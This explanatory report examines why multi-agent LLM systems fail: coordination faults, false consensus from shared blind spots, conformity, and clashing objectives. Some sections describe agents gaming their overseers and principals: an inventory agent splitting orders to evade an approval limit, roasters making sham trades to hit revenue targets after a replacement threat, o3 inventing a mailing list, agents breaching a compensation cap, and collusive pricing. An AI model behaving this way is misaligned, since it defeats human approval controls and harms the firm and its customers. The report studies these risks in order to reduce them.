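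The resulting taxonomy, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of results. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3 per cent of the failures. This group includes several of the problems described above:

| Failure mode | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
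| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.8% |

The figure for withheld information may be low partly because omissions are hard to spot in a log. The remaining two-thirds of failures were classed as design or verification problems. For example, agents did not follow the task's specification (11.8 per cent of failures), approved a faulty result (9.1 per cent) or stopped too early (6.2 per cent). An organisation that improved only the messages between its agents would therefore not address most of the failures.

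Six of the frameworks, running GPT-4o and Claude-3 models, failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks. The frameworks did not all run the same tasks, so these rates do not show which one is best. They are also a poor guide to failure rates in a company, which would normally give its agents easier and more repetitive work. The shares in the table measure how common each failure was among those found, not how much damage it would do.

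### When a team beats a single agent

While Cemri and colleagues sorted failures by type, Barrak (2025) followed individual answers from one agent to the next in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. In a fixed order, a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the problem after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. The agents answered 673 multiple-choice questions from PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (school and university entrance exams). Barrak filled the three roles with eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet (the paper's text and tables give different versions).

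Each combination ran once as a simple pipeline, which only passed the answer along, and once with structured handoffs, which validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when one model filled all three roles.

| Test | Model | Model alone | Simple pipeline | Structured pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | GPT-4o | 43.7 | 57.4 | 77.2 |
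| AGIEval | Claude | 58.2 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| AGIEval | Gemini | 92.4 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| PythonIO | GPT-4o | 69.3 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| PythonIO | Claude | 53.5 | 61.4 | 97.6 |
| PythonIO | Gemini | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| LogiQA | GPT-4o | 67.5 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| LogiQA | Claude | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| LogiQA | Gemini | 84.5 | 81.3 | 85.2 |

Barrak concludes that simple pipelines do worse than a competent single model. The table supports this only for Gemini. Teams of GPT-4o or Claude agents did better than the same model alone, even without structured handoffs, although Claude's gain on LogiQA was negligible. Gemini, the strongest model, gained least from teamwork. With structured handoffs, the Gemini team answered only five more of the 673 questions correctly than Gemini alone. Gemini alone beat every team made up entirely of GPT-4o or Claude agents. A firm whose agent makes too many mistakes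 might therefore try a better model before adding more agents.

Structured handoffs raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons and lowered it in five. The largest gain was 36 points, for the Claude team on PythonIO, but Barrak's other figures suggest that most of it arose before any handoff. Claude answered 96 per cent of the PythonIO questions correctly as the planner in structured pipelines, compared with 54 per cent when it worked alone. A planner receives nothing from other agents, so something else must have caused the improvement, perhaps different instructions. On LogiQA, structured handoffs changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.8 points, which is probably a fairer estimate of what they add because each model's accuracy as planner was about the same as its accuracy alone.

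The study also shows that errors can enter late in a pipeline. Two of the simple pipelines on PythonIO began with Gemini, which alone got 99 per cent of the questions right, and ended with GPT-4o. Both scored 72 per cent, presumably because a later agent replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Across all the structured pipelines, though, agents corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled correct ones. Claude did best as executor, where it corrected a wrong answer in 10 per cent of cases and spoiled a correct one in 0.25 per cent.

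Structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and were roughly eight to ten times slower. Barrak also notes that the method for assigning blame needs the correct answers, which a firm usually does not have while its agents are working. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than running a supply chain.

### Do these findings hold for newer models?

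Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the failure rates are out of date. It is less clear whether the pattern of failures has changed. Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models alone would not prevent these failures, because even organisations of skilled people fail when they are badly structured.

Later evidence supports them in part. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) and researchers at IBM applied MAST to agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Runs with Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes each, usually with one clear point of breakdown. Runs with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 5.3, and small mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions often grew into a general collapse. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also found fewer failures with Gemini-3-Flash than with the other two models it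 tested. The choice of model therefore affects how easily errors spread, but wrongly approving a faulty result was a nearly universal problem in the IBM study.

These later studies compared models and did not test whether a team of agents does better than one agent. Meiklejohn (2026) addresses that question in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, a literature review on a personal blog. The review says that by 2025 developers had found teams to be the wrong tool for focused coding, while Anthropic was using one in production for research. This is one writer's summary, but the difference makes sense because several agents can search for sources separately, whereas changes to one program depend closely on each other.

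An organisation can test whether a team of agents does better than a single agent on its own work by running both on the same tasks, with the same model and a similar budget. It should repeat the comparison when it changes models, because a team that made up for a weak model's shortcomings may add cost without improving results when the model is strong.

### Which remedies would have stopped the error?

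*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) identifies three places to put checks in a multi-agent system: the instructions to each agent, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the final result. Before adding checks, a firm can ask whether it needs so many agents. The table compares the main options, using the misread chart as the test.

| Remedy | What it mainly addresses | Would it have stopped the 105K error? |
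|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow that copies sales from the database | Misreading, drift | Yes, because no model reads the chart |
| One agent instead of four | Failures between agents | No, it could misread the same chart |
| Structured handoff | Ambiguity, omission | Not by itself, because 105,000 is a valid entry |
| Range check on the forecast | Large numerical errors | Yes, if the range comes from that product's past sales |
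| Factory-capacity check in logistics | Impossible plans | Only if the factory cannot make 105,000, and too late to stop the purchases |
| Request for clarification | Ambiguity, invented detail | Probably not, because the number looks clear |
| Final check against the original task | Drift, errors that earlier checks missed | Yes, if it uses the original sales data and comes before any order |

The fixed workflow is the most dependable remedy when the firm already has the number in a database. Ordinary software could supply the sales figures while an agent still interprets market news. Replacing four agents with one is less useful here because, although it prevents misunderstandings between agents, it also removes the handoff where someone could have checked the forecast.

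Structured handoffs work well against vague language. If the grid agent had been required to enter the load that the substation could carry, "stable" would have done no harm. However, a correctly formatted field can still hold a wrong number. The forecasting agent would have entered "105,000" under quantity and "units" under unit, and the entry would have passed a format check. The structure helps indirectly, because software can compare a number in a known field with past sales much more easily than one in a paragraph.

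Strict formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) tested the multi-agent system AgentVerse on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. On two of three tests, more than half the failures occurred because the model did not produce the required format. *MASLab* describes this as an outlier, and stronger models may have less trouble, but a firm should decide in advance what happens when a handoff is not in the required format. Stopping and alerting someone is safer than letting the next agent guess.

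A range check is easy to add and would have caught this error immediately. If the product has sold between 8,000 and 13,000 units in every recent quarter, the firm could hold any forecast below 5,000 or above 20,000. The check would miss 10.5K misread as 15.0K, though that mistake would cost far less. It would also hold a genuine surge, such as the retailer's craze for consoles, so a person must be able to review the evidence and release the forecast. A limit on the forecast is better than a spending cap, because a cap limits the loss but leaves the wrong number in use.

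An agent asks for clarification only if it treats a message as unclear. Explicitly telling agents to ask can help, according to research that Reid and colleagues cite. Such an instruction would probably have prevented the invented order for 5,000 boxes. But the procurement agent had no reason to treat "105,000 units" as unclear. An instruction to query any order more than twice the usual size would have worked, but that is a range check, which ordinary software applies more reliably than a model.

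The final check is whether the finished plan does what the manager originally wanted, which was to meet expected demand at a reasonable cost. Cemri and colleagues tested a change of this kind on ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company. The number of programming tasks it completed successfully rose from eight to thirteen out of 32 (25.0 to 40.6 per cent). Chance could explain much of this increase because the numbers are small. It is also unclear what produced the gain, because the paper's main text describes the change as verification of the whole task, while an appendix describes it as a redesigned review loop. The researchers concluded that simple fixes were not enough to make such systems reliable.

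A final check needs evidence from outside the agents' own reports. A checker that relies on those reports will miss the error, because the forecast, the orders and the factory schedule all agree on 105,000. For IT repairs, Cemri and colleagues advise against letting a model declare its own success and recommend requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alarm. The manufacturer can use the sales database in the same way. The check should compare the whole plan with the database while the orders are still drafts, and the procurement agent should be unable to send an order until the plan has passed. The firm can test the check by planting a false forecast (fault injection).

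## When is agreement among agents poor evidence?

An organisation that doubts one agent's answer can put the same question to several agents and act only if they agree. Two accountants who check an invoice separately seldom make the same mistake, but agents may agree on a wrong answer, which is called false consensus. One cause is monoculture, where agents with similar models make the same mistake even before they communicate. The other is conformity bias, where agents that start with different answers move towards the same one as they communicate. The organisation needs to know which cause it faces, because hiding the agents' answers from each other prevents conformity but doesn't fix a weakness they share.

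### Five checkers with one blind spot

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical fraud-detection system with five specialised agents, all adapted from the same base model. Fraudsters discover a pattern of wording that the base model misreads, so all five agents let their payments through. The system reports high confidence because the agents agree, and the fraud continues until human auditors spot the pattern.

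Suppose a bank has five agents check each payment and blocks it if any of them objects. Each agent misses 10 per cent of frauds. If their errors are independent, all five miss the same fraud with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000. Now suppose that 5 per cent of frauds exploit a blind spot common to all five. Each agent misses all of these and, independently, about 5.3 per cent of the others, so its miss rate is still 10 per cent. But all five now miss about one fraud in 20, which is 5,000 times as many.

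If a share *s* of frauds exploits the common blind spot and each of *n* checkers misses a share *m* of all frauds, the probability that every checker misses a given fraud is *s* + (1 − *s*)((*m* − *s*)/(1 − *s*))ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 10,000 frauds and adds a majority vote for comparison.

| The bank lets a payment through if | Frauds missed, independent errors | Frauds missed, common blind spot |
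|---|---|---|
| One checker, working alone, clears it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two checkers both clear it | 100 | 526 |
| At least three of five clear it | 86 | 513 |
| All five clear it | 0.1 | 500 |

With the blind spot, a second checker prevents almost half the misses, but three more prevent only another 26. Adding more checkers of the same kind could never bring the number of misses below 500. The number may even rise, since fraudsters who find a blind spot have an incentive to use it more.

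Testing the checkers one at a time can't reveal the problem, because each has a miss rate of 10 per cent in both columns. The bank has to give two checkers the same frauds and count how many both miss. Out of 1,000 known frauds, independent checkers would both miss about 10, and checkers with the shared blind spot about 53. The test set should include novel types of fraud, as Reid and colleagues recommend, because familiar ones may not fall within the blind spot. They also suggest measuring how similar the agents' outputs are, but warn that agents can express the same idea in different words and so look more diverse than they are.

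### Do different models make different mistakes?

The bank could instead buy its five checkers from five vendors. This helps only to the extent that the vendors' models make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the results of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

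Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. Chance agreement was rarer there because most questions had ten options. The 60 per cent figure applies only to the 71 models on HELM, although Reid and colleagues attribute it to all 350 models in their 2026 report.

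Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Vendor names can be a poor guide to how similar two models' errors are. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

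The 60 per cent covers only questions that both models got wrong. It does not measure how often that happens, so it is not the chance that a second model repeats the first one's error. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, two wrong checkers always agree, so the bank should look at how often both are wrong. The rate of agreement on wrong answers is more useful where many wrong answers are possible, as in a demand forecast, because people find it convincing when two agents separately arrive at the same number. Some of the agreement probably also comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too.

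*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a test of just over 12,000. If each model had failed half the questions independently, the chance of finding any question that all 37 failed would have been less than one in a million. Some questions were very hard, which explains part of the overlap, and a few may have had a wrong answer in the answer key.

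Agreement among models is poor evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote did not always select that answer. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, because a firm has to test the models before it knows which is best.

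### Agents that adopt each other's answers

Researchers study conformity in language models using a method adapted from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, he asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many people repeated that answer. To test a language model, researchers write the other participants' answers into the prompt.

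Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested four small open models (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters). For factual questions, they selected ones that a model had answered correctly on its own, then showed it the same wrong answer from up to nine participants. All the models conformed to some extent, and generally more often as the number of participants grew. Unanimity was what misled the Llama model, since its accuracy hardly fell when the participants gave a mixture of wrong answers.

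The models conformed more on questions where they were initially less confident. For Llama, conformity was also higher in subjects where its accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects). Agents are therefore most likely to follow each other on hard questions, where a firm most wants a second opinion.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, found conformity in larger models too, though small models might be unusually easy to sway. They tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning and language questions, with six other agents answering first. In some set-ups, the model had also seen those agents answer earlier questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly in the group.

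| What the other six agents did | Average of five large models | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer, with no earlier rounds | 23.5 | 24.4 | 10.0 |
| Were right in earlier rounds, then wrong | 31.3 | 37.9 | 15.3 |
| Were wrong in earlier rounds, then right | 47.2 | 26.6 | 43.2 |

In the last row, the models abandoned a correct answer that everyone else was now giving, apparently because the group had been wrong before. A history of working together can therefore make models trust a group too little as well as too much.

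Asking an agent whether other agents influenced it is an unreliable check. When Weng and colleagues questioned Qwen2-72B about 260 cases in which it had conformed, it denied any influence in 253 of them. Llama3-70B acknowledged influence in 160 of its 254 cases.

Developers have since replaced all these models, but conformity has not disappeared. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose between words from a list, both alone and after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

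With ten participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if they sometimes used it themselves. The increase was 30 points if they had never used the word but it meant nearly the same as their favourite, and there was no increase for a word with a very different meaning. Most of the effect was present with five participants, and even one participant raised the rate by 22 points for a word the models sometimes used.

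This test is narrow, and choosing a near-synonym isn't an error, so the results don't show how often these models would give up a correct answer. If the pattern holds for business decisions, agents would resist an absurd claim from their peers but accept a plausible one, such as a forecast that is 15 per cent too high. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps might lead a model far from its own view, though they did not test this.

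### When listening to others helps

Seeing other agents' answers can also help an agent correct its mistakes. In another of Weng and colleagues' set-ups, where the six other agents gave the right answer, Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1 per cent of the answers it had got wrong alone. When the other agents were wrong, it gave up 28.9 per cent of its correct answers.

A firm can use these two rates to estimate when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose the model alone is right on 70 per cent of questions, and the group whose answers it sees is also right on 70 per cent, independently. The model corrects 11.8 per cent of all answers (30% × 70% × 56.1%) and changes 6.1 per cent from right to wrong (70% × 30% × 28.9%), so its accuracy rises to about 76 per cent. But if the group fails on exactly the same questions as the model, it cannot correct any of the model's errors. Accuracy stays at 70 per cent,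 and the firm sees complete agreement on the 30 per cent of answers that are wrong.

The benefit of voting also depends on the checkers' independence. Even though the checkers shared a blind spot, a majority vote of five roughly halved the bank's misses. That may be worth paying for, as long as the bank does not expect the much larger improvement that independent checkers would bring.

Exchange also helps when agents can check whether a suggestion works. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in a shared online environment, agents competed to complete as many computer games as possible in a week. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that some agents chose games that were going well for others and scored more than they would have alone. Without the group chat, agents stuck with whichever game they tried first. The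 score gave them evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

### How an invented list became a fact

The same experiment also produced a false consensus. In mid-2025 a group of agents was organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. AI Digest, which runs the Village, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

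All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search.

A file can look like independent evidence for a claim that an agent made in a chat. Reid and colleagues note that every agent that found the empty file treated it as proof that the list was real. AI Digest adds that the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and write them into their own memories. An agent that later consulted its notes would find support for the list there too, even though the file and the notes both stemmed from one invention.

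The agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so using models from different companies did not prevent the failure. The models differed in how often they made things up, and o3 did so most often. But diversity helps only if some agent checks the claim against something other than the shared chat and files, and none did so effectively.

Accounts differ on how the episode ended. Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in, while AI Digest reports that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed. Either way, the correction came late. The conformity experiments can't show whether late correction is typical because, as Reid and colleagues point out, they measure how easily an agent accepts a wrong answer, not how firmly it keeps to that answer afterwards.

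Tekofsky cautions that events in the Village show what can happen, not how often. Later models did better, and GPT-5.2 had not invented resources as o3 had. Still, a company's agents could repeat the mistake with more ordinary claims. Suppose the manufacturer's forecasting agent writes in a shared file that a retailer has promised a large order, and the procurement agent copies this into a supplier brief. A month later, the production agent finds two documents that agree, but both rest on the same unsupported sentence.

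### Models that judge other models

Firms often have a language model review their agents' work because staff can't read it all. This judge can miss the agents' mistakes because it makes the same ones. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

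The overall score can look accurate even when the judge misses many errors. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge works through the same questions and approves the answers that match its own. It gets 15 wrong, 10 of them on questions the agent also got wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on six of those 10, the judge approves six wrong answers. It also rejects five right answers because its own answers to those questions are wrong. The judge reports a score of 81, close to the true score of 80, although it has approved 30 per cent of the agent's errors.

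Conformity could make this worse if the judge reads the agent's answer before working out its own, though the experiments above did not test judges. A firm can avoid the problem by having the judge answer first and compare afterwards. This does not remove shared blind spots, so the firm also needs to calibrate the judge against human verdicts and count the errors it approves separately from the correct answers it rejects.

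### What the remedies do and what they cost

Blind first answers are the simplest protection against conformity. Each agent answers before it sees what the others have said, and the software stores that answer. The agents can then discuss the question, and the firm can see which agents changed position and whether new evidence justified the change. The method requires one extra answer from each agent. Reid and colleagues recommend it but cite no test of how well it works.

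Another recommendation is to vary the order in which agents speak, so that the same agent doesn't always set the direction. This takes little effort, but it doesn't protect any particular decision, because one agent still speaks first in each discussion.

An assigned dissenter reduces conformity in some models and increases it in others. Zhu and colleagues added a participant who gave a different wrong answer from the rest, and this alone reduced conformity in the models most prone to it. But when Weng and colleagues had one of the six agents disagree with the others after all had earned the model's trust, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from about 30 to 40 per cent. In the same set-up, asking a model to double-check its answer halved Llama3-70B's conformity rate but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5 to 45 per cent. A firm should test either remedy on its own models before relying on it. A dissenter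 that objects to everything also wastes time, and people soon learn to ignore it.

Agents build up less trust and distrust in one another when they keep a shorter history. Llama3-70B adopted a previously reliable group's wrong answer on 33.9 per cent of questions after one earlier round and on 44.4 per cent after five. However, cutting the history may also remove instructions and corrections that the agent needs. A brief summary might have kept the AI Village agents' mentions of the list but dropped the warnings that the list did not exist.

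The main remedy for monoculture is to use different models, which costs more because the firm has to maintain several sets of instructions and contracts. The firm may also have to accept a less accurate model. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms chose better applicants when they used the latest models than when they picked models at random from a wider set. The latest models made more similar errors, but their accuracy mattered more than the loss of diversity.

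The opposite can be true when any single objection is enough to stop a mistake. Suppose the bank pairs one of its checkers with a less accurate model that misses 15 per cent of frauds, but whose errors are independent of the checker's. Together they miss 150 frauds in 10,000 (10% × 15%), compared with 526 for two of the original checkers. Real models are unlikely to be fully independent, so the bank should choose the pair by counting the frauds that both models miss instead of assuming that a different vendor means different errors. A fixed rule in ordinary software may add more independence than another language model.

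A firm can guard against invented facts in shared files by recording where each entry came from (its provenance). A label showing that Sonnet had created the file, with no source and no contents, would have made the file much less convincing. The software should attach the author and time automatically, since an agent that invents a list can also invent a source for it. The firm also has to instruct agents to give less weight to unsupported entries, and check that they do.

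Checking agents' answers against outside facts, as the manufacturer does with its sales database, helps with both causes of false consensus, but it can be expensive when the facts are hard to obtain. Suppose the bank handles a million payments, of which 10,000 are fraudulent, and its five checkers miss 500. Auditors who reviewed cleared payments at random would need to examine almost 6,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the 500. Customers' reports of payments they did not authorise would reveal many of them more cheaply. The bank can then add each reported fraud to the test set and see whether all five checkers miss it.

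## What happens when agents' objectives conflict?

Checking the facts doesn't help when agents have accurate facts but incompatible instructions. A warehouse manager looks good when the shelves are full, while a finance manager looks good when little money is tied up in stock. If each department writes its target into its agent's instructions, the agents' objectives will conflict too. Such agents have mixed motives, meaning that their objectives partly align and partly conflict. Both need the firm to keep selling, but one favours holding more stock and the other favours holding less.

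### How two agents defeat an approval rule

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer with an inventory agent, which tries to keep products in stock, and a cash-flow agent, which tries to minimise the money tied up in unsold stock. One product occasionally sells out, so the inventory agent orders enough for a three-month buffer. The cash-flow agent starts delaying purchase orders. The inventory agent responds by marking every order as critical, and the cash-flow agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000. The inventory agent then splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

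Suppose one of these orders is worth $60,000 and would have earned a 5 per cent bulk discount. Splitting it into seven small orders costs the retailer that $3,000 discount, and the chief financial officer sees none of the seven. Both agents still meet their targets, even though the retailer also runs out of some products when the delays succeed and overstocks others when they fail.

A human buyer might also split orders, but would know why the approval rule existed and could be fired for evading it. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent lacks information about a firm's standards of conduct unless someone supplies it. The agent also faces no real consequences for breaking those standards.

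The retailer could spot the problem in its purchase records. If more and more orders fall just below the limit or carry a "critical" label while both agents' scores stay steady, the agents are probably working against each other.

### Why inflated demands pay

A simple game shows why neither agent backs down. Each agent can make a moderate demand or an inflated one. For example, the inventory agent can ask for six weeks of stock or three months. The table gives the inventory agent's score first and the cash-flow agent's second.

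| | Cash-flow agent moderate | Cash-flow agent inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory agent moderate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Inventory agent inflates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other agent is moderate, an agent gets 4 points by inflating and 3 by being moderate. If the other agent inflates, those scores fall to 2 and 1. Each agent therefore gains a point by inflating whatever the other does, so both inflate and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by being moderate. Two rival manufacturers face the same prisoner's dilemma when each considers a risky agent, but here one firm bears both losses.

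A penalty of 2 for inflating reverses the result, so moderation now scores higher whatever the other agent does. Against a moderate agent, moderation scores 3 and inflating scores 2. Against an inflating agent, moderation scores 1 and inflating scores 0.

This assumes that the firm catches every inflated demand and never penalises a moderate one. If it catches a share *p* of inflated demands and penalises a share *q* of moderate ones, the penalty must exceed 1/(*p* − *q*). A firm that catches 60 per cent of inflated demands and penalises 20 per cent of moderate ones needs a penalty above 2.5. Inflated demands are hard to identify when only the inventory agent has the sales forecasts, because a request for three months of stock may be justified.

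The game also assumes that each agent acts to raise its own score. An LLM agent does this only as far as its instructions, training and feedback lead it to. A penalty in a quarterly report will not change the agent's behaviour if the agent never reads the report and nobody rewrites its instructions.

Real agents also deal with each other more than once. Suppose each agent responds to a single inflated demand by inflating its own demands in every later round. An agent that inflates first then gains one point now but loses one in each later round, so it does better by staying moderate if the chance of another round is always above one half. But agents that respond to each other can also escalate, as the retailer's did.

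### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure according to the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents fail to work together even though they share a goal. In conflict, they fail to work together because their goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as two sellers keeping prices high when customers need them to compete.

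Communication affects each type of failure differently. Two agents that both book a room for the same meeting can avoid the duplicate by telling each other what they have booked. The inventory and cash-flow agents would still have opposing targets however much they communicated. Colluding agents may use an extra channel to collude more effectively.

### What agents did in simulated firms

The retailer is hypothetical, but Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a similar weakness in spending limits. They simulated a customer-service operation where agents in five roles, such as billing and retention, dealt with the same customer in turn. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a finance agent reviewed larger requests. The firm also capped each customer's total at $40 a quarter, and the agents could look up earlier payments.

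The combined payments broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although each payment was within the agent's own limit. All ten models broke it in at least two of their six runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in two, while Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3 did so in all six. When the agents were under more pressure to perform, they made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. The simulated customer was designed to seek repeated payments, so the runs test how well the cap holds against a persistent customer, not how often ordinary customers would exceed it.

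Agents can also cooperate against the interests of the people they work for. In *CoffeeBench*, however, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) found no contact between rival roasters when six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain of two farms, two roasters and two retailers. In 90-day runs where each agent's only goal was to maximise its firm's net income, none of the eight models tested as a roaster traded with or messaged the other roaster.

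The researchers then told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced, and that no other measure mattered. GPT-6 Astra always ran one roaster, and four different models took turns running the other. When Astra ran both, each firm sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 of revenue but made no profit from the swap. The table shows how many runs out of three contained such inflated trades.

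| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target | Net-income target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swap could also raise net income, because each firm counted its sale as profit while the overpriced coffee it had bought stayed on its books at the price it had paid. In one run, a roaster turned away retailers' orders because filling them would have used up the overpriced stock. Revaluing stock at the end of the run removed most of the gain. The two Astra agents then found a milder version of the swap, selling each other specialty coffee at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

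Three runs per combination is very few, since an agent that accepted such deals half the time would refuse all three in one case out of eight. The threat of replacement was also unusually blunt. Even so, two departments with revenue targets could do something similar by overcharging each other for internal services. The charges would cancel out in the company's accounts but raise both departments' scores.

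Hard bargaining can mislead a firm in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most in the 90-day runs, partly because it offered farmers an average of 15 per cent less than their asking price, compared with 2 to 9 per cent less for other models. Sugiura and colleagues describe this advantage as largely a transfer from the farms. If the farm and the roaster were departments of one company, the roaster's agent would look successful, but the company would gain almost nothing from the lower price.

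Agents may also overuse a shared resource. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, five agents share a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and discuss its use each month. Reid and colleagues report that most groups given neutral instructions quickly exhausted the resource, even though a sustainable strategy was available. They also give the example of a firm whose agents share a daily pool of credits for an online service. If ten agents share 1,000 credits and each tries to use 150, the pool runs out two-thirds of the way through the work, and even an agent that needs only a few more credits has to stop.

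Agents that reason better do not necessarily cooperate more. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, so a free-rider can gain without contributing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free-riders in these games. People have a similar weakness, with contributions that typically start fairly high and fall over repeated rounds.

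### Do games predict conduct at work?

An agent that is greedy in a prisoner's dilemma may not be greedy in a real negotiation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) argues that tests should specify the setting because a model's tendency to cooperate varies between settings. The coffee experiment supports this, as GPT-6 Astra left its rival alone when it had no fixed target, made inflated trades when it had one, and failed to complete any when the rival refused.

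Ma and colleagues compared models more broadly, on five workplace risks including the compensation cap, and no model was safest on all five. The models' rankings on any two risks were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean identical rankings). If results on one simulated office task predict results on another so poorly, a fishing game is unlikely to be a reliable way to choose a purchasing agent.

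Games may still have some predictive value. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports a link between how cooperative agents are and how well they work as a team on scientific tasks. But a research team shares a goal, so the link may not hold for departments with opposing targets.

A firm can use games to find situations worth testing, such as a shared budget or a target that is hard to reach. It then needs to test its own agents in those situations, with their actual instructions and tools, although even a detailed simulation can differ from real use.

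### When the other agent belongs to another organisation

The retailer can rewrite the instructions of both its own agents, but not those of a supplier's agent. Companies are getting closer to having their agents negotiate with each other. Reid and colleagues report that Walmart already uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, although people still negotiate for the suppliers.

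Two organisations may use the same word differently. When a supplier's agent promises "delivery on 1 March", "delivery" may mean the day the goods leave the supplier's warehouse, while the buyer's agent schedules production for that morning. A structured handoff will not reveal the difference, because both agents fill in the same field correctly.

Information can become distorted even when agents pass it along within one firm. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, agents relayed information about a customer's discount, and the final email to the customer misstated whether the firm had approved the discount or submitted it for approval in 38 of 150 runs. In one run, a finance manager personally favoured an 18 per cent discount that the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out the lack of approval, and the customer records listed the request as "reviewed". The email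 then told the customer that the discount was approved.

The other side may know more. A supplier's agent that has negotiated with the same buyer fifty times may have learned the highest price the buyer accepts. It can also falsely claim that stock is scarce, and the buyer's agent cannot inspect the supplier's records to check. Reputation offers little protection if an agent can return under a new identity.

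Sellers' agents can keep prices high without an agreement. Each observes that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so it stops cutting. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in local markets with two or three sellers after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not LLM agents, but LLM agents have also reached unusually high prices in simulations. A firm has little incentive to check whether its agent is keeping prices high, because the firm gains and its customers pay.

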